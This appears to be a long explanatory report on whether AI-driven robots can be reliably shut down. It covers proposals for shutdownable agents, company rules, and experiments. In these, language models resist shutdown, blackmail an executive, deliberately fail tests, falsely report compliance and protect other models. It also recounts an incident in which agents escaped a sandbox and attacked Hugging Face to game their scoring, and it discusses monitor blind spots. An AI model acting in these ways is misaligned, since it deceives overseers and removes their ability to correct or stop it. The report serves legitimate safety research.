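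An agent can also still manage the news. In one case, it raises its expected score for a long run from 2.5 to about 3.3 by first building a helper that will resist shutdown if a coin lands the right way. The advantage disappears if building the helper costs a dollar. Thornley therefore expects the problem to be rare, but this depends on such preparations being expensive.

### Training experiments with small language models

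To train this behaviour, Thornley and colleagues give a program the same task many times and reduce its reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The program can't remember its earlier choices. In the method's reward formula, collecting coins worth *c* earns

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *i* is the number of the attempt, *k* is how many run lengths are available, *a* is how often the program has already chosen this length, and *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of this length. The experiments on larger networks set λ to 0.9. If there are two lengths and the program has chosen the long one twice, a third long run multiplies its reward by 0.9 and a short one by about 1.11. Without a memory it can't take turns, so the best it can do is choose at random and then collect as much as possible.

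Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested the method on simple programs in a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Each grid had coins to collect and a button that delayed shutdown. The networks collected about three quarters of the coins available in the time they had chosen, which was 11 or 18 percent better than conventionally trained networks, depending on the algorithm. They scored about 0.75 on a scale where 1 means an even choice between lengths of time.

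A fuller account of the project on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about short and long runs. Before training, Qwen gave the long runs a 99.5 percent probability on new questions, and Llama gave them 79 percent. After training, both models gave them close to 50 percent and still almost always picked the better of two runs of the same length.

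The more important test used 500 questions of a kind the models had not been trained on. In these questions, as in the table above, a model could delay its shutdown by accepting a lower score at every length.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average probability of paying for a delay** | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| **Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer** | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

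In theory, the first row should fall to zero. After training, a model that always gave its most likely answer would almost never accept a loss to delay shutdown, but Qwen would still do so three times in ten if it chose answers according to their probabilities. Llama also became reluctant to influence its shutdown when doing so would improve its score however long it ran, so it may partly have learned to avoid that type of answer. Qwen came closer to the intended pattern. The questions also stated the chance of shutdown and what the model would lose by changing it, information that a robot in a kitchen won't be given.

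Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices too much performance. If pressing a delay button gives a program time to collect far more coins, a program trained this way still presses it only half the time, and the loss grows with the value of the coins it misses. Thorstad compares the program's reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that, jailed or not, he will be better off with the money, and forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley replies to this kind of criticism that the agent isn't making a mistake, because it has no preference for the longer run. This shows that the agent is consistent, but an owner may still prefer a robot that behaves carefully enough to be allowed to finish cooking.

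In a reply on LessWrong, one of the researchers conceded that the preferences alone also don't guarantee that an agent won't create others that resist shutdown. The researcher expects exact copies to inherit the safe preferences, and attempts to build anything else to be easy to notice, since the agent won't sacrifice anything to hide them.

### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving a machine shutdown as its final goal. People control the button and press it after the machine has done something useful, which gives the machine a reason to work. If it escapes their control, it can press the button itself and do no further harm. Goldstein and Robinson call this a tripwire because the shutdown would reveal that the machine had become capable enough to escape.

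The robot with the pan now prefers being told to stop to finishing the frying, so it has no reason to mute its microphone or cover its button. But it may be able to get the order sooner by tipping the pan towards somebody than by cooking dinner. Soares and colleagues had warned in 2015 that a machine that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that people will press it.

Goldstein and Robinson consider the problem less serious than it looks. In one respect it is easy to solve, since people can fulfil the machine's goal at any time by switching it off, which leaves it little need to carry out a threat. But a kitchen robot's threat may itself be dangerous, and an owner who gives in teaches the robot that threats work. The owner could refuse to switch off a robot that misbehaves, but that is when people need an emergency stop. Designers could add a separate emergency stop that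 doesn't count towards the robot's goal, but the robot would then have a reason to avoid being stopped that way.

### What companies ask of their models

The leading AI companies mostly write down the behaviour they want and train their models towards it. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut them down. A model may object, or decline to help with something it considers wrong, but it should not resist through deception, sabotage or escape. Anthropic wants this priority to hold whatever the model's other values and however much it trusts its own judgement. In principle, this avoids the weakness of the off-switch game, in which a robot stops deferring to people if it is confident enough.

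The constitution also distinguishes between people whose instructions Claude should follow, such as its users, and everyone else, whose instructions it should treat as information. A guest who shouted "stop" at a robot running on Claude would therefore give it a good reason to stop, but not an order. Musk made no such distinction when he described his spoken command in 2022.

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to adopt goals of their own, such as preserving themselves or evading shutdown. They also call for a time limit on longer tasks that a model carries out independently, after which the work must end unless the user renews the limit. A robot cleaning an empty house could stop safely at such a limit more easily than one holding a pan.

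Both documents were written mainly for software, where stopping halfway usually leaves only an unfinished file. Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that shutdown is hard to define for a machine that controls heavy equipment, because an immediate halt could endanger people nearby. A robot that accepts every order to stop, as these companies ask, could still spill the oil when it stops.

Neither Tesla nor xAI, which makes Musk's Grok models, appears to have published comparable rules for the AI in Optimus. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 discusses loss of control over its models, but not what a robot should do when someone tells it to stop. Musk's example of his "laws of robotics" at AI Day was about harming people, not accepting shutdown.

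## Experiments in which AI models faced being shut down

Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models in writing to accept shutdown. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether language models do so when stopping would leave a task unfinished. Nearly all of these tests took place only in software, but the same kind of model could plan a humanoid robot's work.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

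Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, ran the best-known test, described in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). A model had to solve a short series of simple maths problems and enter a command to get each new one. After a few problems, a notice warned that entering the command again would shut down the machine. The model could enter it anyway and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

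According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the researchers tested 13 models in more than 100,000 runs. Ukranews reported that 8 of the 13 resisted shutdown at least once in 1,000 runs when the instructions didn't mention it. Thorstad gives resistance rates of 88 to 95 percent for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, whereas Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 usually let the shutdown happen.

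The researchers then added an order to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent of runs. Grok 4's rate was 67 percent when it was told to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished. It fell to 2 percent with the strongest wording, quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, which was that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

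Those orders were part of the user's message. A company that builds a product on a language model can also give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, that apply before any user writes. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, notes that Palisade found more resistance when the order was in the system prompt. This is a problem for robot makers, because the system prompt is the obvious place for a rule about stopping. *The Law of Stop* reports that some models resisted in up to 97 percent of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

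All these rates date from 2025 and describe models that have since had successors.

### Self-preservation, unfinished work, unclear orders or role-play

A model might resist shutdown for several reasons, and each suggests a different change that should make the resistance disappear.

| Explanation | Change that should reduce resistance |
|---|---|
| The model acts to preserve itself | Make the shutdown temporary instead of permanent |
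| It gives too much weight to finishing the task | Send the shutdown notice after the task is done |
| Its instructions conflict, and it can't tell which comes first | State clearly that shutdown comes first |
| It treats the situation as a puzzle or a story | Make the situation look real |

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reported several of these tests, run on DeepMind's own version of Palisade's maths task. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given no advance instruction about shutdown in 1,000 runs, and in only 7 percent of them it immediately entered the command that would shut it down. DeepMind counted every other action as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the other 93 percent were not necessarily sabotage.

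When the instructions warned that a shutdown might come and told Gemini to comply, its compliance rate rose to 84 percent. In some of the remaining runs, the model did nothing because it took this to be the right way to accept a shutdown. DeepMind then stated in the instructions that shutdown took priority over everything else and that the model should keep asking for the next problem. With these instructions, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs.

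The model also complied every time when the researchers added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one, a warning that should have increased resistance if the model was acting to preserve itself. It did the same when they went back to the original instructions but sent the shutdown notice after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave the same results in about 500 runs each. In a small replication that began in December 2025, BlueDot found that o4-mini resisted in about 15 percent of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none with DeepMind's.

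A test with no failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, if a million robots each received one stop command a year, there could be about 3,000 failures a year.

DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour in this test, though it did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. Palisade's own clarified instructions had worked less well, which DeepMind confirmed by trying them. The two groups disagree less than this might suggest. Palisade's researchers titled the 2026 journal version of their paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, attributing the resistance to the unfinished task and not to a survival instinct. Turner reports in the Live Science article *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* that Palisade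 has also acknowledged having no robust explanation for why models sometimes resist.

The evidence on whether the models were role-playing is mixed. Gemini's written reasoning treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle in 33 percent of the failed runs without a warning and 89 percent of those with one, though fewer runs failed with a warning. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game may assume that the real challenge is to take it without ending the game.

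In 2025 Anthropic placed models in a simulated company where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down, and leading models blackmailed the executive in 79 to 96 percent of runs, according to *The Law of Stop*. In another version, Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was a test. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a reason to vary how realistic a test looks. The difference makes it hard to dismiss all such behaviour as playing along with a test, but it doesn't prove that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail, because the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into.

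Below DeepMind's post, one commenter objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what the theory predicts. The coffee robot described earlier has no survival instinct either. The commenter expected that developers could suppress each bad behaviour with an explicit instruction for now, but thought this would stop working as models became better at long tasks. Someone replied that a goal a user has just set is importantly different from one a model carries from task to task, and that the problem is much easier to solve if a sentence in plain English is enough to override the user's goal.

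When a robot resists being shut down, the person standing in front of it hardly cares at that moment whether its priorities were unclear or it had learned a goal of its own. The difference does matter to the maker, who could fix unclear priorities with better instructions but would probably have to retrain a model that had learned its own goal. The DeepMind result is good evidence that unclear priorities were the main problem in this test. It provides little evidence about learned goals, because the only goal in the test was a list of maths problems.

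### How much the 2025 results prove

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. But he gives four reasons why Palisade's study is weak evidence that a machine would resist shutdown when it was about to cause a catastrophe:

- The task involved no significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
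- The problem that remained after an order to allow shutdown lay largely with one model, Grok 4.
- DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the resistance in the three models it tested.

The strongest point is that a model treating a maths quiz as a game might behave differently if the shutdown notice said somebody was in danger. Anthropic's experiment offers some evidence against this. In a deliberately extreme version, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. But that was also a simulation, and the models may have recognised it as one.

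Clear instructions are less reassuring for a household robot than for a computer program. DeepMind's researchers wrote their instructions after reading how the model had misunderstood the earlier ones. An owner shouting "stop" at a robot can't do that, so the robot's maker would have to anticipate the misunderstandings. DeepMind also said that its wording might fail in a modified version of the test.

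Thorstad's objections to relying on one task and one unusual model were fair when he made them in June 2026. Larger studies that autumn covered many more tasks and found failures in models from several companies, but the failure rates depended heavily on what the researchers asked the models to do.

### A robot dog with a red button

Palisade Research also tried the experiment on a physical robot. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, which was under discussion by February 2026, describes a language model controlling a four-legged robot that had to patrol a room. The model received images from the robot's camera and sent the robot movement commands. Pressing a large red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

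After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials, the true rate on the robot could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the two results are compatible. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in simulation.

The demonstration shows that a model can connect what it sees through a camera with its own shutdown, and act before the shutdown takes effect. This is the second premise of the argument that a machine would resist being shut down, which is that the machine's model of the world includes the button. A program that only worked on maths problems in text could not have shown this.

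The button was physical, but the stop depended on software the model could reach, and the model had time to act between the press and the shutdown. A button wired to safe torque off would have given it neither the access nor the time. The result is a good argument for keeping the main computer out of the stop circuit, but it doesn't show that a robot would get around a circuit built that way. It also doesn't show whether the model would have kept people away from the button beforehand, because the researchers counted what it did after the press.

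### Direct orders to stop, October 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting a stop request into recordings of ordinary programming work. Each model received the work so far, then the request, and had to respond. The researchers used 50 tasks from each of three collections, six wordings of the request and ten insertion points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

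The models could also check whether a request came from the trusted operator. Earlier tests had no such check, so a model that ignored an order might have mistaken it for an attack. With the check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on software repairs, 3.6 percent of those on command-line tasks and 1.4 percent of those using recorded conversations with real programmers. These failures included postponing the stop or continuing to work, which are much milder than sabotage.

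The table gives the results for the command-line tasks. The last column covers tests in which the researchers hid a stop request in a file or database result that the model would read during its work, and obeying that request was a mistake.

| Model | Ignored real request, check available | Ignored real request, no check | Obeyed hidden request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
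| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Grok 4.6 ignored very few shutdown requests, although Grok 4 had resisted shutdown more often than any other model tested in 2025. The two tests are too different to show how much of the drop is improvement, but it would be wrong to apply the 2025 rate to xAI's newer models.

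Without the verification check, the models that rarely ignored a real request to stop were often easy to stop with a false one. Musk's spoken command would have the same weakness because anyone could give it. A wired button avoids most of the problem because pressing it shows that somebody is within arm's reach, so the planner doesn't need to verify the request.

Models sometimes kept working even after the check had confirmed that the stop request was real. These cases made up 60.8 percent of the failures in the recorded conversations. Some models said the task came first or was nearly finished. When told that it had used most of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. The plainest request, which politely told the model to stop now and not continue, was the closest to what somebody would say to a robot. It failed more often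 in those conversations than any other wording, and Qwen ignored it 18.2 percent of the time.

The order worked better when it gave one reason, that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This produced the lowest failure rate in all three collections, perhaps because the models then had nothing left to finish. That fits the explanation that models give too much weight to their tasks.

Biyani and colleagues note that a model could score perfectly on their test and still manipulate people into never asking it to stop. The third of the six conditions, that the machine does not keep people from pressing the button, therefore remains largely untested. OpenAI has described an internal model that learned it would be shut down and considered a way to restart itself but dropped the idea, according to 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026).

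### Leaving the decision to the model, November 2026

Zhang and colleagues studied a different situation, in which a person leaves an AI agent to handle something that affects the agent itself. An agent here is a language model that can act through software tools. In one scenario, an agent working in a hospital pharmacy has to report a fault in its own dose checks, and the report will get it taken out of service. The person explains the problem, leaves the decision to the agent and says nothing more.

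Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents showed self-preservation 26.4 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by behaviour, whatever the reason for it, and include agents that hesitate or protest before complying. In 70 percent of these cases, or about 18 percent of all runs, the step the person needed did not happen. Rates by model ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

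In the October test, Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored no more than about 1 percent of direct orders when it could check them. The scoring differs, but the gap is most likely because obeying an order is easier than deciding to remove oneself. A stop button gives a robot an order, while asking the robot whether it is still safe to use leaves the decision to the robot. These results suggest that its maker should not rely on the answer.

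Agents were also more likely to block an unwelcome step when they had to carry it out themselves. In 12 scenarios that the researchers varied systematically, agents blocked the step to preserve themselves in 24 percent of runs, compared with 16 percent when the step would happen unless they interfered, even though they objected more often in the second case. This is another reason to build a stop that works without any action by the main computer.

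The study also gives better evidence on motives than the maths task did. Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode cut the blocked cases from 24 to 12 percent. Agents cited their own fate in 3 percent of runs instead of 10, while the share citing the task stayed at 12 percent. Arranging for the work to be covered roughly halved the cases that cited the task but didn't change those that cited the agents' own fate. So both explanations seem to be right for some runs, and each needs its own remedy.

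The researchers also compared pairs of scenarios that asked for the same decision but changed who would be harmed. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24 percent of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 percent when the score had no consequences. But agents also protected other things. They resisted deleting their own memory in 10 percent of runs, and in 54 percent when it contained the only copy of a free clinic's notes. They protected an ordinary software tool from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves.

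For a robot, an emergency stop is closer to the restricted mode than to deletion, since it normally erases nothing. A maker could make that clear to the planner and arrange for someone else to finish urgent work. However, milder consequences reduced the blocked cases by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but made almost no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Role-play cannot explain most of the behaviour either. In at least 95 percent of the runs for which the researchers had the models' reasoning, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B wrote that they were probably in a test, yet they still showed self-preservation in 29 and 48 percent of runs, respectively. Telling agents that they were in a test reduced the rate of self-preservation only from 68 to 60 percent. Qwen's reasoning did look more like playing an assigned part than protecting itself, while Kimi's was mostly about the people who depended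 on it.

Some of what the study counts as self-preservation may be good behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person in 43 percent of its cases. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but many owners would prefer a robot that asked.

In 35 percent of the runs with self-preservation, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9 percent it falsely reported that it had. A stop circuit with its own sensors would not depend on the agent's promises or reports.

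### Models that protect other models

In a factory or care home with many robots, one AI system might supervise another. Computer scientists at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested what happens when supervising properly would get the other system shut down. Kahn (2026) reported their results in April in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*.

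All seven models in the study sometimes protected the other system without being asked. Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a system it had worked with well in 99.7 percent of trials. Other models gave failing systems better marks than they deserved. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused to take part, which at least lets a person see the problem and stop the system another way.

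The models also responded differently to their own shutdown when another system was present. Gemini 3 Pro blocked its own shutdown in 31 percent of trials when it knew of another system, compared with 1 percent otherwise. Testing one robot alone could therefore miss a problem that appears when several work together.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know the cause. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training text, and safety training that makes a model treat deleting another AI as a form of harm. Google DeepMind had reported in March 2026 that blackmail and sabotage by models facing their own shutdown almost disappeared when the instructions did not stress the importance of the goal. Song said her team's instructions did not stress the goal's importance, so such emphasis does not seem to explain why models protected other systems.

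Later tests also found this behaviour. Researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford found that agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3 percent of cases, according to an October 2026 report by AOinform, a Russian-language news site that relied on the German newspaper Bild. In the November study by Zhang and colleagues, when agents resisted an instruction to shut down a related agent, they directly intervened to prevent the shutdown in 70 percent of cases.

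These experiments make it harder to dismiss the possibility of one robot releasing another's stop button, although none involved two physical robots.

### Retraining can change the result

A shutdown test shows how a model behaved when it was tested, and further training can change that behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for ordinary-looking training material with an unexpected effect on behaviour. The system found 6,575 sets of such material, each containing only about 150 questions and answers. The sets covered eight kinds of behaviour, including resisting shutdown.

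AI researchers who read samples of the material predicted its side effect correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 percent of the time. The system found these sets by searching for them, mostly using a very small model, so the study does not show how often such effects arise by accident. But many of the sets also worked on larger models and models from other families.

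An over-the-air update that trained a robot to fold laundry better could therefore also change how it responds to "stop", without anyone at the company intending the change or noticing any sign of it in the training material. A maker would have to repeat its shutdown tests after every update to the planner, including those unrelated to stopping.

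## When the AI is not inside the robot: the Hugging Face incident and data-centre shutdown

Testing a robot's planner after every update checks how the planner behaves, but what a stop button can shut down also depends on where the planner runs. If it runs on a computer in the robot's chest, cutting all power to the robot stops the planner too. If it runs in a data centre, a button on the robot stops only the body, and the planner keeps running and can still use any other systems it has access to.

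### Which parts of Optimus need a connection

Tesla does not appear to have published a full account of which Optimus computations run on board and which run on remote machines. At AI Day in 2022, Tesla engineers showed a computer in the robot's torso, based on the one in the company's cars, that processed camera images and had a wireless connection.

Balance control almost certainly has to run on the robot. A robot that starts to tip needs corrections many times a second, while a signal to a data centre and back can easily take 50 milliseconds and sometimes doesn't arrive at all. A large language model is harder to run on board. A single data-centre AI chip can draw 700 watts, which would drain the 2022 prototype's 2.3 kWh battery in a little over three hours even if nothing else used power. So a plausible design keeps movement control on the robot and sends some of the planning and conversation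 elsewhere. This is a guess about Optimus, and a smaller model might do the planning well enough on board.

The remote part can also be a person. In July 2025 an Optimus served popcorn at the opening of Tesla's diner in Los Angeles. According to Electrek's *Tesla teleoperated robot failed while serving popcorn on first day*, employees confirmed a person was operating it remotely. The robot froze during the first day, and staff told visitors it had lost its connection. If that explanation is right, losing the connection had the same effect as a stop command.

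A button wired to the motor drives still stops the robot if the planner is remote, but the planner keeps running. Suppose a factory's scheduling software sends a robot to take a crate off a high shelf, and a worker presses the stop button because a colleague is kneeling underneath. The software records the robot as unavailable and sends another to fetch the same crate. It does this without hostility, as it would after any breakdown, and has no information about why the worker pressed the button. A household planner might also go on placing orders or unlocking doors after its robot had stopped.

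Stopping a robot ends the danger only if the danger comes from its body. In July 2026, OpenAI had to stop a large number of AI agents that had no bodies.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran them as agents on isolated virtual computers, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

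The table combines that account with the dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
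| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal server until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and began exchanging messages again | Nobody intervened |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and removed it |
| 16–17 July | Continued working against OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
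| 19–21 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, trace the attack to its own models and say so publicly |

OpenAI therefore found evidence that its own agents were involved nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face and twelve days after the agents regained internet access. A decision to stop the test after the June alert would have come two weeks before the break-in.

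No one switched the agents off at the height of the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. By the morning of 12 July many of the runs had ended, including those of every agent the investigators identified as a central coordinator. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped, partly for this reason and partly because the agents had found little they could use.

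Hugging Face pushed the intruder out of its own systems, but it could not have shut the agents down. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but did not know that they were attacking anyone, so a well-built off switch would have made no difference that week.

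The incident is a real example of the *Terminator* case, in which machines pursue a goal against people, though the goal here was more mundane. Many of the agents had tasks that seemed impossible and were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. They had misunderstood the scoring, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their results. Nobody had ordered the attack or taken control of the agents from outside.

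It is less clear how far this applies to a household planner. The agents' task in the tests was to break into software, and OpenAI had removed protections that its customers' models have. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a robot maker would need to know that those protections were also in place during its own training and testing, and OpenAI had not extended all of them to its internal tests.

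### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools, both in training by trial and error and in tests. The monitor is an AI system, and its most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and says it eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

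The most useful part of the new rule may be that when staff are unsure, they need a reason to let the test continue. In June the test kept running because they saw no need to stop it. The rule resembles the safety processor that halts a robot when the regular "all is well" signal stops arriving.

Half an hour is still a long time for software. The technical report also sets OpenAI a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered, so the two periods together could last an hour. During the July incident, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly 600 an hour. The attack on Hugging Face spread from the first machine to several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so an hour's delay would have left time to prevent most of it. A 30-minute limit is useless for a robot arm swinging at someone's head. The person in front of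 the robot, or an onboard circuit, has to stop it.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and a new attack would be harder to detect.

Automatic shutdown would remove the delay. Pausing a program in a data centre is usually harmless, but if the program is a planner that controls robots, some of them may fall. Suppose a million robots share one planner and each runs 16 hours a day, so that about 670,000 are active at any moment. If shutting down the planner makes one in a thousand of them fall, about 670 robots will fall at nearly the same time. For a data-centre switch to be safe, each robot would need enough software on board to stop safely without the planner, for example by finishing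 a step, putting down a pan or lowering a person it is holding.

### Noticing in time

All of these procedures start with an alert, so they are only as good as the monitoring. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which has since been followed by newer models. Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time, caught 12 on only some runs, and missed 20 every time.

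If the monitor caught each of those 12 attacks between one and nine times out of ten, a single pass would catch between 23 and 47 percent of the 40 attacks. Running it again would help with the 12, but not with the 20 it always missed. Adding a second monitor would help more than rerunning this one, provided the second missed different attacks. The evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

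Monitoring may also get harder. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on the models it had tested before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. This is a problem for OpenAI's new procedure, which relies heavily on reading what a model writes while it reasons. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, complains that companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind.

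In August, AISI reported an incident of its own, in which agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken action against real people, beyond what their task called for. The institute paused its riskiest tests and promised real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI specialises in dangerous AI behaviour, yet it made real-time monitoring a condition of restarting its riskiest tests only after something had gone wrong, so it would be optimistic to expect every robot maker to have such monitoring from the start.

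A child near a robot can notice a swinging arm or a tipping pan as well as an engineer can, but neither can see a planner sending messages to other machines. A stop button on the robot's body therefore works best against visible dangers, and somebody else has to watch for the rest.

### Copies, spare machines and one bad update

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI was in a strong position to shut the agents down. It controlled the computers they were running on and could call on the whole company and outside experts. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which was receiving little traffic.

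Nothing in the technical report suggests that this version was hiding or doing harm. The first search, ten days after the alert, had missed it. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and companies save many versions of it during training. Ending one running program does not delete the file or its copies, or stop other programs that use them. If someone had taken a copy to another company's computers, OpenAI could not have stopped it by switching off its own computers.

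Axios also points out that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Much of this is deliberate, because companies want their online services to survive a power cut. If one data centre fails, another takes over its work, so a robot's planner can stay available even after somebody cuts the cable to one of them. The operator can still shut down the whole service, but needs an up-to-date list of every place where it runs and a command that stops the system from automatically replacing the parts that have been shut down.

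In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent held back because its next action seemed unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO", and the first treated this as permission and went ahead. Robots that coordinate their work would therefore also need a rule that no message from another robot can lift a stop.

A faulty update can also disable many machines in a fleet, even with no clever agent involved. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but that did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and people had to repair many of them by hand.

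Suppose a bad update makes a robot injure someone once in every 10,000 hours of operation. A million robots running 16 hours a day would cause 1,600 injuries on the first day. If the maker had sent the update to only 1 percent of them and waited a day, there would have been 16 injuries, and the maker could have cancelled the rest of the release. Releasing updates in stages is a kind of off switch for robots that have not yet received the fault. It fails against a hostile update that behaves normally until a set date and then changes every robot at once.

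Stop buttons on a million robots are then the best protection, but they are slow because a million people have to learn of the problem, and some of the robots will be working in empty houses. A maker could add a broadcast command that can stop robots but never restart them. This would be much faster and still keep to Musk's 2023 pledge that a person's decision to stop the robot is final. But anyone who stole the command could freeze the whole fleet, including robots carrying hot oil.

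### Chips that need permission to run

Some proposals put the switch beneath the software, in the chips that AI runs on. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid operating licence. In a typical design of this kind, the chip would check three things:

1. A protected part of the chip holds a key for recognising genuine licences.
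2. The licensing authority sends a digitally signed licence that is valid for a fixed period.
3. When the period ends, the chip stops or slows down unless a new licence has arrived.

The authority shuts a system down by ceasing to renew its licence, so it doesn't have to reach the system or send it a command. This is an advantage over an ordinary shutdown order, which an AI system might block or a hacked computer might not carry out.

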